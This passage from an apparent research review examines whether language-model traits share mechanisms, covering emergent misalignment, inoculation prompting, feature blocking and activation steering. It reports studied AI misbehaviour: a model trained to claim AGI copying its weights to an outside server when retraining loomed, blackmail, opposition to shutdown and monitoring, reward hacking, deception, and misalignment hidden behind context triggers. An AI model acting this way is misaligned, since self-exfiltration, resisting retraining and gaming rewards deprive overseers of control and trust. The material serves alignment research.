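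Drift can also explain some of the asymmetry. If almost any training lowers care for the user but doesn't change punitiveness, training for punitiveness will lower care, while training for care will not affect punitiveness. The low figure of 0.18 may therefore be weaker evidence about links between traits than it first seems.

### The text of the training answers

Fine-tuning can also pass on habits of the model that wrote the training answers. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from three other models, none of which was told to show a particular trait. They then compared the shifts in Llama's traits with the trait differences between each of those models and the original Llama. The correlation was 0.90 for answers from Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for answers from GPT-4.1-mini. For Nemotron-120B it was 0.38, no better than chance.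 These figures may be slightly too high because the shifts and the differences are both measured from the same Llama baseline, so they share its errors.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the example answers, so some of the measured spillover may be a shift towards Claude's habits. Such a shift would also make the three models' matrices resemble each other, since all three learned from the same answers. The correlation of 0.71 between models is therefore only weak evidence that their internal links are alike.

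A natural answer also never expresses just one trait. Answers that show certainty often sound less accommodating too, which could explain much of the fall of 2.2 in agreeableness even if the two traits aren't linked inside the model. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the training text's contribution from the model's.

### Different methods, different spillover

Suppose a model had a fixed link between each pair of traits, so that raising A by one unit always changed B by the same amount. A system prompt, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning might differ in how far they moved A, but each would change the other traits by the same amounts per unit of change in A. Apart from noise, the matrices for one model would be very similar across methods.

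Reinforcement learning predicted the results of supervised fine-tuning in the same model at only 0.42, well below the 0.71 from doing the same fine-tuning in other models. The text alone doesn't determine spillover either, since few-shot examples drawn from the same answers that Hunter and colleagues used for fine-tuning predicted its results at 0.67 in the base Qwen model and at the 0.16 already mentioned in the chat version.

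Noise from single runs lowers all these correlations, but it probably doesn't explain the gap. Across models, the supervised matrices correlate at about 0.69 and the reinforcement learning matrices at 0.63. If we take these figures as the matrices' reliabilities, two methods with identical true effects should correlate at roughly √(0.69 × 0.63), or 0.66, rather than the observed 0.42. The estimate is rough because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the 0.63 comes from averaging two models.

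Differences in drift are a more serious alternative explanation. Fine-tuning can undo a model's earlier training, whereas a system prompt doesn't change the weights. Two methods could therefore produce different matrices even if the links between traits were the same under both. Subtracting each method's drift before comparing the matrices would be a fairer test. The current results show that fixed links can't fully explain spillover, though some may exist alongside the drift.

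These results are also compatible with a shared mechanism if the methods act on different parts of the model. In the invented example of flattery and giving way on facts, one method might strengthen the common component z while another strengthens only e1, which affects flattery alone. In the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, post-training selects among characters that a model learned during pre-training. Hunter and colleagues consider this account "directionally correct" but conclude that it doesn't explain why spillover depends on the method.

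### Three factors

Hunter and colleagues ran their factor analysis on 73 to 89 altered copies of each model, which avoids the differences between companies that affect Petrova and Burden's result. They analysed 19 of the traits and found three factors. These factors recurred in all three models with a similarity of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the best 5 per cent of random results.

Power-seeking and sycophancy load on the first factor (0.81 and 0.73), together with narcissism, claims of superintelligence and risk-taking. Agreeableness and care for the user load on the second, as does punitiveness, with the opposite sign. Honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics make up the third. Sycophancy's grouping with narcissism rather than agreeableness is surprising, because Shah and Mishra found that models playing agreeable characters flattered more.

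The number of factors depends on pooling the four methods. The runs that used supervised fine-tuning to raise a trait support only one or two factors. Self-preservation has almost no loading on any factor, as in Petrova and Burden's results. Yet it rose sharply after the models learned to claim sentience, so a trait can respond strongly to training even if it barely loads on any factor.

In an earlier version of their study, Hunter and colleagues also looked for their factors inside a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and measured how each run changed the average activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes pointed partly the same way, because a common direction made up about half the length of each change. After they removed this direction, traits with opposite behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs were. Of the six behavioural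 factors in that version, only empathy reappeared more clearly than chance would predict. Average activations are a coarse measure and could miss a shared component that is active only on certain prompts, but these results give little support for treating the behavioural factors as mechanisms.

### Experiments on a single trait

Researchers who train only one trait can spend more effort on controls. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to claim to be conscious and measured changes in their stated preferences, including sadness about shutdown, a desire for memory and opposition to monitoring. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2026) write in *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI* that training on this narrow claim shifted a broad cluster of opinions, though less in open models than in commercial ones.

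The sentience result from Hunter and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but neither experiment shows what connects the traits. In most fiction, a conscious machine doesn't want to be switched off. A model that has learned to claim consciousness may therefore generalize to the rest of the character, in which case the claim causes the other statements. Alternatively, the training may have strengthened a single character that produces both the claim and the other statements.

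Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested what models do as well as what they say. They fine-tuned three models to claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), and for each one they trained a control on matching questions to deny being AGI. The AGI-claiming GPT-4.1 averaged 5.35 on a composite score for concerning behaviour, compared with 3.90 for its control. In one scenario, where the model learned that retraining was imminent, the AGI-claiming version copied its weights to an outside server in both runs, while the control never did. The two open models differed from their controls by only +0.25 and −0.10, within the margin of error.

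These results rest on 20 transcripts per model and one training run per condition. The control wasn't neutral either, since in a separate test, training GPT-4.1 to deny being AGI made it blackmail people much less often than the original model did. Commenters on the post suggest that training the model to claim to be AGI may have taught it to lie or be arrogant, or evoked a conman's persona. Training another copy to make the same claim modestly would help separate the effects of the claim from those of arrogance.

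Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used a stronger control in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, then fine-tuned five models on them. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The difference, about 4 points, is a rough estimate of how much warmth increased sycophancy rather than ordinary error.

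Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style. The cold models were about as reliable as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Drift caused by fine-tuning in general would have affected both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training didn't weaken every safety behaviour. But the warm rewrites may still contain small signs of agreement with the user, which would teach sycophancy directly even if warmth and sycophancy shared no component.

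Training a model on one trait sometimes has little effect on related traits. Hunter and colleagues found that risk-taking and power-seeking load on the same factor, so we might expect training for caution to reduce power-seeking. But *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports only minor changes in power-seeking and most other indicators, although every model came to prefer more immediate rewards. This is only weak evidence against using the factor to predict the effects of training, because the two studies used different models and tests, and lowering a trait may not have the opposite effects of raising it.

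### Eight kinds of misbehaviour after training on bad data

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, applied a similar approach to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including insecure code, wrong medical advice and false answers in mathematics. Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 questions. For each dataset, they dropped test questions on the training subject, so that a model trained on wrong medical advice didn't count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

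The score is (r′ − r) / (1 − r), where r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. It measures the share of the possible increase that occurred. Before fine-tuning, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers to 70 per cent of the deception questions. Fine-tuning added about 12 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the score is about 0.4. The same 12-point increase would score 0.12 for a behaviour that started at zero. This partly explains why deception shows the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets.

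For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The average score was 0.233 after training on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls, so the prompts, format and amount of training can't account for the misbehaviour. The thirteenth control, for insecure code, had mostly different prompts, and one model misbehaved after training on it, with a score of 0.275. Training on good answers also made the controls less deceptive, with an average deception score of −0.114, which could have hidden some drift towards misbehaviour.

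A principal component analysis of the 104 combinations of model and dataset found that one component accounts for 77.5 per cent of the variance, and all eight behaviours load on it in the same direction. But Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average, so the analysis mostly compares eight models. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. A model that barely changes will score near zero on every behaviour, and one that changes easily will score high on most. Some of the 77.5 per cent may therefore reflect how strongly each model responds to fine-tuning, whatever mechanisms produce its behaviours.

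The behaviours also varied in ways that one overall score can't capture. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight questions commonly used to detect emergent misalignment. The two models in a pair usually had similar average shifts, but in 68 per cent of pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference within a pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they re-tested the same fine-tuned model on different samples of questions. They trained each combination only once, so this comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

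Deception accounted for most of the largest disagreements. Averaged over the eight models, training on false mathematics answers produced a misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but a deception score of 0.31. Training on insecure code also produced a rate of zero, but a discrimination score of 0.18. If one internal factor raised all eight behaviours in fixed proportions, two datasets that changed it by the same amount in the same model would produce the same pattern of scores. The different patterns suggest that the datasets also affect some behaviours separately, either through other components or because models learn different things from their answers.

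## Can two traits that arrive together be trained apart?

When one round of training strengthens two traits, a researcher can change the training so that it still teaches the first but encourages the second less. If only the first then appears, the model can learn it without the second. In most experiments of this kind, researchers study emergent misalignment and try to separate a narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, from a broad tendency to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

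### Insecure code for a security class

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer was only code, with a security hole the user hadn't asked for. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

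As a control, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for code with security holes and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Training on this version didn't cause similar misalignment, and neither did training on secure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated both controls on GPT-4.1 with seven training runs each, and misalignment on the same questions stayed near zero.

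Because the answers are identical, learning to write insecure code can't by itself make a model broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the class version still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent makes the difference. An assistant seems malicious when it slips a security hole into someone's program, but not when it gives a teacher the insecure example they requested. The control doesn't fully isolate intent, though, because the new requests also mention security holes openly, unlike the old ones.

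Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models didn't become broadly misaligned in the same way, and the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests. This is a double dissociation, so a single process is unlikely to explain both compliance and broad misalignment. The two kinds of training data also differed in subject and format, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

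### Inoculation prompting

The class control changes the training prompt so that it explains something odd in the answers. Inoculation prompting generalizes this method. A researcher adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, trains the model on the same answers as before, and then tests it without the request.

Tan and colleagues tried the method on two traits that were easy to measure. They rewrote the answers to school math problems in Spanish and in capital letters, so that every example had both traits. They then fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, each with a different training prompt, and tested all three on unrelated questions with a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers.

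| Training prompt | Replies in capitalised English | Replies in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

The copy with the neutral prompt learned both traits, so its replies rarely fall in either column. The other two mostly showed only the trait that their training prompt hadn't mentioned, although no training answer was in capitalised English or ordinary Spanish. The share of capitalised English depends on the test prompt, and fell to 35 per cent when that prompt didn't ask for concise answers. In GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish during training also made the model learn capitals less strongly, and Tan and colleagues don't know why.

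We can be fairly sure that Spanish and capital letters don't share a mechanism, so this experiment uses them to check the method. Every training example contained both traits, and ordinary training taught both, but a one-line change to the prompt separated them.

The prompt seems to work because it already makes the model show the trait being trained. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it further on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it didn't start speaking German as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt didn't stop German from spreading to other prompts. A model that already answers in German as Alice needs little adjustment to fit German answers, so training is less likely to change its behaviour everywhere.

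The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking (getting high marks by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) and on unpopular tastes in art and music, and all three datasets made the models broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment, but the models kept the narrow habit even without the prompt. A placebo prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors didn't protect models trained on insecure code. This rules out the explanation that any difference between the training and test prompts is enough to reduce misalignment.

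These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues describe a case from reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used inoculation prompting in Anthropic's production training, where models can learn to reward hack on coding tasks. A prompt can make a hack acceptable, for example by stating that hacking is allowed, while the scoring stays the same. Inoculation prompting substantially reduced the broader misalignment. A model can therefore learn different things from the same rewards, depending on how the prompt presents the rewarded behaviour.

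### Why some pairs don't separate

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simple formula for when the method should work. Take a trait scored from 0 to 100 and define four quantities:

- N is the original model's score under a neutral prompt.
- P is its score under the inoculation prompt.
- D is the level of the trait in the training answers.
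- k is the share of any change learned under the inoculation prompt that carries over to the neutral one.

If training succeeds, it moves the score under the inoculation prompt from P to D, a change of D − P. The score under the neutral prompt therefore becomes

N + k(D − P).

Suppose playfulness and empathy both start at 20, the training answers score 80 on both, and k is 1. Ordinary training raises both to 80. Suppose also that a prompt asking for playful answers raises the original model's playfulness to 80 and its empathy to 70. After inoculated training, playfulness will be 20 + (80 − 80) = 20, as intended. Empathy will be only 20 + (80 − 70) = 30, because the inoculation also blocks most of the gain in empathy.

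These numbers are invented, but Wichers and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-4.1 mini. When the training answers were playful and brief, inoculating against brevity removed almost all the brevity and kept nearly all the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. k was consistently close to 1 across 32 combinations of training answers, prompt and trait, and fell a little when the change was large.

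Whether this method separates two traits therefore depends on whether a prompt for one also brings out the other. A shared component could cause that, but so could ordinary writing habits, since playful replies also tend to be warm. The formula contains only behaviour scores, so its result can't show which of these is the cause.

It also leaves some results unexplained. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was a base model trained on solutions that passed the given test but failed on other inputs. The inoculation prompts helped in this case too, although by the formula they shouldn't have, because none of them made the original model cheat this way.

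Their experiment separated praising the user from agreeing with wrong answers, though most people would call both sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B Instruct on conversations in which a user solves a math problem correctly and the model praises the user and confirms the answer. Because the user was always right, the model also learned to confirm wrong answers. Training prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise the model gave later, but it still agreed with wrong answers about as often as after ordinary training, or more often. Most training prompts stating that the user's solution was correct did reduce this agreement. The model can therefore learn to agree without learning to praise as much.

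Small changes in the wording of a training prompt can determine whether two traits can be trained apart. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. A researcher who had tried only the "Respond" version might have concluded that agreement could not be separated from the rest of what the model learned.

### What a separation shows about the original model

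Suppose a researcher trains a model to flatter without making it give way on facts. In the invented example, the training may have raised e1, which affects only flattery, and left the shared component z unchanged. Both traits would still depend on z and would rise together if other training strengthened it. The experiment would therefore show that one trait can change without the other, but not that the two had separate mechanisms in the original model.

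The original model seems to influence which behaviours change in emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning and could use them to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. These predictions don't identify which component of the model is responsible.

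A failed attempt to train the traits apart is also hard to interpret. The two traits may depend on one component that training can't avoid changing. But the researcher may also have chosen a poor prompt, or the training answers may contain signs of both traits. There may also be a way to learn one trait alone that the usual training procedure never finds.

### Is there a narrow solution?

Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training answers. Many settings of the weights can fit the same answers. For example, a model that learns to give bad medical advice might become harmful in general or only on medicine. If training always ends at the general solution, the narrow one may not exist, or it may exist but be harder to reach.

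Simple changes to the training procedure have not separated the two traits. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen coding model every 10 steps during fine-tuning. Models trained on insecure code began to differ in alignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while they were still getting better at writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues therefore doubt that stopping early would help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that kept the model better aligned at a similar or lower loss.

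Adding a penalty gives training a reason to look elsewhere. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who used a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to find fine-tuning directions that avoid broad misalignment. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the fine-tuned model's probability for each possible answer and q is the original model's, one version is

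KL = Σ p ln(p / q).

Suppose a user says they are bored, and the original model gives a harmless reply with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.01), or about 1.2. If the probabilities stay the same, it is zero. When a researcher adds the divergence to the loss on questions outside medicine, the model can still learn to give bad medical advice but is penalized for changing its other answers.

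So a narrow solution seems to exist. The inoculation experiments support this, since they also produced models with the narrow habit and little misalignment on standard questions. It is less clear why ordinary training tends to produce the general solution. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil*, a 2026 blog post by Intelligibberish, lists three reasons from research: the general solution has a lower loss, withstands perturbations better and has more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pre-training. This account is second-hand, but Tan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Turner, Soligo and others for the idea that the general solution is more stable.

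It would make sense for a general change towards bad advice to reach a lower loss than a narrow one. The general change helps with every training example, whereas the narrow one needs the same change plus some way of restricting it to one subject. The original model may also have a single component that already affects many kinds of harmful behaviour, which would make the general change easier to learn. Either explanation would produce a preference for the general change, so the preference alone isn't evidence of a shared component.

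### Blocking features during training

If researchers suspect that a particular internal feature connects the two traits, they can prevent training from using it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) does this by removing chosen directions from the activations. For a vector of activations h and a direction d of length 1, it replaces h with h − (h · d)d, so later layers receive nothing along d. Betley and colleagues cite this work as evidence that suppressing "misaligned" activations during fine-tuning can substantially reduce misalignment.

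Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty instead of removing the feature. They work with a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, chosen from tens of thousands. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, and looked for the latents responsible in three steps:

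1. They compared the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and kept the latents in layer 20 whose average activations had changed most.
2. They steered with each latent, and kept those that could make the original model misaligned and also make the misaligned model behave better.
3. They ranked the remaining latents by how much they could change behaviour without making too many answers incoherent, and selected 20.

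They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty added to the loss. For latents that rise with misalignment, the penalty is the square of any increase above the original model's value, and for latents that fall with misalignment, it is the square of any decrease below that value. Changes in the other direction are not penalized. A coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss.

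Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time on new test prompts, compared with 0 per cent for the original. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21 per cent, and a λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze all layers after the twentieth, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent and incoherence stayed near its normal level, so damage to the model's writing can't explain the drop. The model still learned to give bad financial advice.

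Blocking the same 20 latents also reduced emergent misalignment when the model was trained on other subjects. Averaged over six domains, the reduction was 93 per cent at one setting of λ, with a 4 per cent relative fall in how well the model learned the bad advice it was trained on. In controls, blocking random latents, or latents chosen solely because they had changed most, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

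This is more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than a spillover matrix can give. Training on bad advice about different subjects seems to make this model broadly misaligned largely through the same features. The model can also learn to give the bad advice without strengthening those features, which shows that the narrow habit can be separated from the broad misalignment.

With longer training, however, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The latents might have changed their meaning during training, but this is less likely because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well. Later layers might have learned to bypass the block, but misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen. The third explanation was that the model had come to produce misalignment through other features in the same layer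 or earlier ones.

To test this, the researchers replaced the misaligned model's activations at layer 20 with the original model's while it wrote its answers. The misalignment disappeared without an increase in incoherence or refusals, so the cause was already present at that layer. A new search found more latents there that could steer the model towards misalignment, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The first 20 latents are therefore an important route to broad misalignment, but training can produce it through other latents when those are blocked.

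### Traits tied to a context

Training data can also pair things unintentionally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray and colleagues, 2026) attributes some unintended behaviours of leading models to training data that vary in format and style. For example, if most examples in one format have curt answers, a model may learn to be curt whenever it sees that format. The format and the tone would then go together only because of how developers assembled the data.

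Wichers and colleagues deliberately built such a pairing. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. The model learned to use ambiance as a shortcut and did badly on test reviews where the pattern was reversed. Training prompts that described the pattern prevented most of this loss, but prompts that named food or shoe size in place of ambiance worked much less well. A researcher therefore has to know about a pairing before inoculating against it, which is harder when the pairing arose by accident.

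A pairing can also hide a trait from ordinary tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Twenty per cent were for fish dishes and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a question described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, although the question had nothing to do with recipes.

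They found the same when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. After training on a mix with 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Training on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations worked much better, but the rate with the Python prompt was still 0.41 per cent, about ten times the rate without it.

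Inoculated traits can return too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, and the model then called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of replies when asked its name. Inoculating with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. But when the test included the same prompt, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test included a prompt very similar to it.

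Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduces the problem without removing it. GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When given that prompt after training, it produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further training with human feedback.

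Surface features of the data can make a trait look easier to remove than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples erased emergent misalignment almost immediately. Much of this effect was due to differences in answer length. After the experimenters made the lengths comparable and kept the content, they could repeatedly make the same models misaligned and then aligned again.

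These results also bear on the class control. Betley and colleagues measured insecure code on coding tasks and misalignment mostly on ordinary questions. A single mechanism active only in contexts like the training data could produce insecure code on the coding tasks and normal answers to the ordinary questions, so it would look like two mechanisms. Dubiński and colleagues therefore put the standard questions inside a request about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 trained on the class version of the data now gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 trained on secure code still gave almost none.

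The class framing had therefore hidden some of the misalignment in GPT-4.1. It probably also prevented much of it, because models trained on the original insecure code give misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time on the standard questions. This comparison is rough because the prompts differ. In GPT-4o, training on the class version led to only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers with the class prompt and 0.4 per cent with a coding template, compared with 20 per cent on the standard questions after training on the original insecure code. In GPT-4o at least, the habit of writing insecure code and the broader misalignment seem to have been learned separately.

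## If steering one trait moves another, do they share a mechanism?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can create a link between two traits as well as reveal one. Steering leaves the weights alone, so if steering one trait moves another, the second trait must already depend in some way on what the researcher changed. Steering is therefore a more direct test of how the finished model works, but the second trait can move for several reasons that don't involve a mechanism specific to those two traits.

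### How to make and apply a direction

The usual method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one trait. Ong, Sim and colleagues made about 50 pairs for each behaviour in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They wrote one prompt in each pair to bring out the behaviour and the other to suppress it. They recorded the activations in one layer at the end of each prompt, subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's, and averaged the differences over all pairs. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction v of length 1. If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, the difference would be (2, 0) and v would be (1, 0).

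To steer the model, the researcher replaces the activations h in that layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the dose. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Ong and colleagues also multiply α by the typical length of the activations in that layer, so a dose of 0.02 is a push of 2 per cent of that length.

Steering works better in some layers than in others, so for each model Ong and colleagues found the range of layers where it reliably changed the target behaviour and chose one near the middle. The choice of layer can affect which other traits move. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the directions for the same two attributes could be nearly perpendicular in one layer and strongly opposed in another.

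The strength of steering also affects the results. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The target trait usually rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout as strength increased. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two models and found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect.

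Ong and colleagues therefore set a separate dose range for each direction, using the widest range in which every sampled answer passed two checks. The first limits the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the original model predicts the text, to 20 per cent. The second rejects overly repetitive text.

### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, empathy and strictness in refusing requests, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some steering directions didn't reliably change the behaviour they were meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable directions, respectively. The study still included the remaining behaviours as possible side effects. It used six varied sets of 16 test prompts, including ambiguous requests, coding tasks and borderline harmful questions, because a change in a behaviour can appear only on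 prompts that could elicit that behaviour.

For each direction and prompt, Ong and colleagues generated four answers at each of five doses. A judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line through the 20 scores for each behaviour. If the doses run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the line rises from 2.0 to 2.4, the slope is 0.4 / 0.04 = 10. The cross-effect M is the average slope over all 96 prompts, and multiplying it by the width of the dose range converts it to points on the judge's scale.

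To decide whether a cross-effect is real, they calculated

t = M / (s / √96),

where s is the standard deviation of the 96 slopes. Each Gemma model has 3,432 cross-effects to test. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 172 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects at all. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / 3,432. Every effect up to that rank counts as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant effects to about 5 per cent.

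After the correction, 33 per cent of the cross-effects were significant in Gemma-3-4B, 49 per cent in Gemma-3-12B and 50 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detecting harmful intent changed nine.

The measurements are fairly repeatable. Matrices built from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a second judge from another model family agreed with the first at 0.93. It is less certain that the scores measure the behaviours they are named after. One of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement reached the 0.70 target on only four.

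As a control, Ong and colleagues steered with random directions. The scores changed by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the side effects. But this control covered only six cells with one random seed. It is also a weak test, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will barely overlap with anything the model uses. Yang and colleagues include a more closely matched control. They shuffle the labels that mark which examples show the trait, then calculate the difference of means as usual. The resulting direction comes from the same text but is no longer tied to the trait.

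### A general change of style

A single pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance in each model's matrix. At one end, the model elaborates by showing more initiative, giving more examples and preparing learners for new ideas. At the other end, it gives minimal answers and writes punchier copy. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy, initiative rose by 1.09 points, the largest side effect in that model. These two behaviours may have nothing in common except that both involve saying more.

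A tendency by the judge to give longer answers higher marks doesn't seem to explain the pattern. In answers without steering, the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores accounts for only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. The elaboration pattern also remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for the judge's usual response to length. Steering therefore seems to change how much the models elaborate, but whatever produces that change affects too many behaviours to explain why two particular traits go together.

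Elaboration explains only part of these effects. For 43 to 50 per cent of the significant effects, most of the effect came from something else, and at least 80 per cent kept their sign when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern. Elaboration also accounts for less of the effect on the main safety behaviours, such as refusal, in the two Gemma models than in Qwen2.5-7B. A link between two safety traits could therefore be largely due to style in one model but not in another.

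Some behaviours also shift no matter which one the researcher steers. The identity of the affected behaviour alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in side-effect size, while the identity of the steered behaviour explained 5 to 15 per cent. This shift resembles drift in fine-tuning, and researchers can subtract it in the same way.

### Thoroughness and uncertainty

Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. Noise probably does not explain these pairs, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts at random, at least 95 per cent of the pairs showed the same signs in both halves. A thorough answer may cover the limits of the evidence, while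 a model steered to disclose uncertainty may do so and then stop.

Researchers often judge whether two traits are linked by the cosine similarity of their directions,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The value is the same in either order. It therefore gives one prediction for both effects, and when the effects have opposite signs, that prediction must be wrong about at least one of them.

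An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, coverage and doubt. Its thoroughness score equals its coverage. Its disclosure score is half its coverage plus its doubt, because answers that cover more are longer and have more room for caveats. The steering direction for thoroughness is (1, 0). The direction for disclosure is (−0.6, 0.8), because the prompts that brought out doubt also happened to lower coverage. The table shows the effect of one unit of steering.

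| Steered behaviour | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
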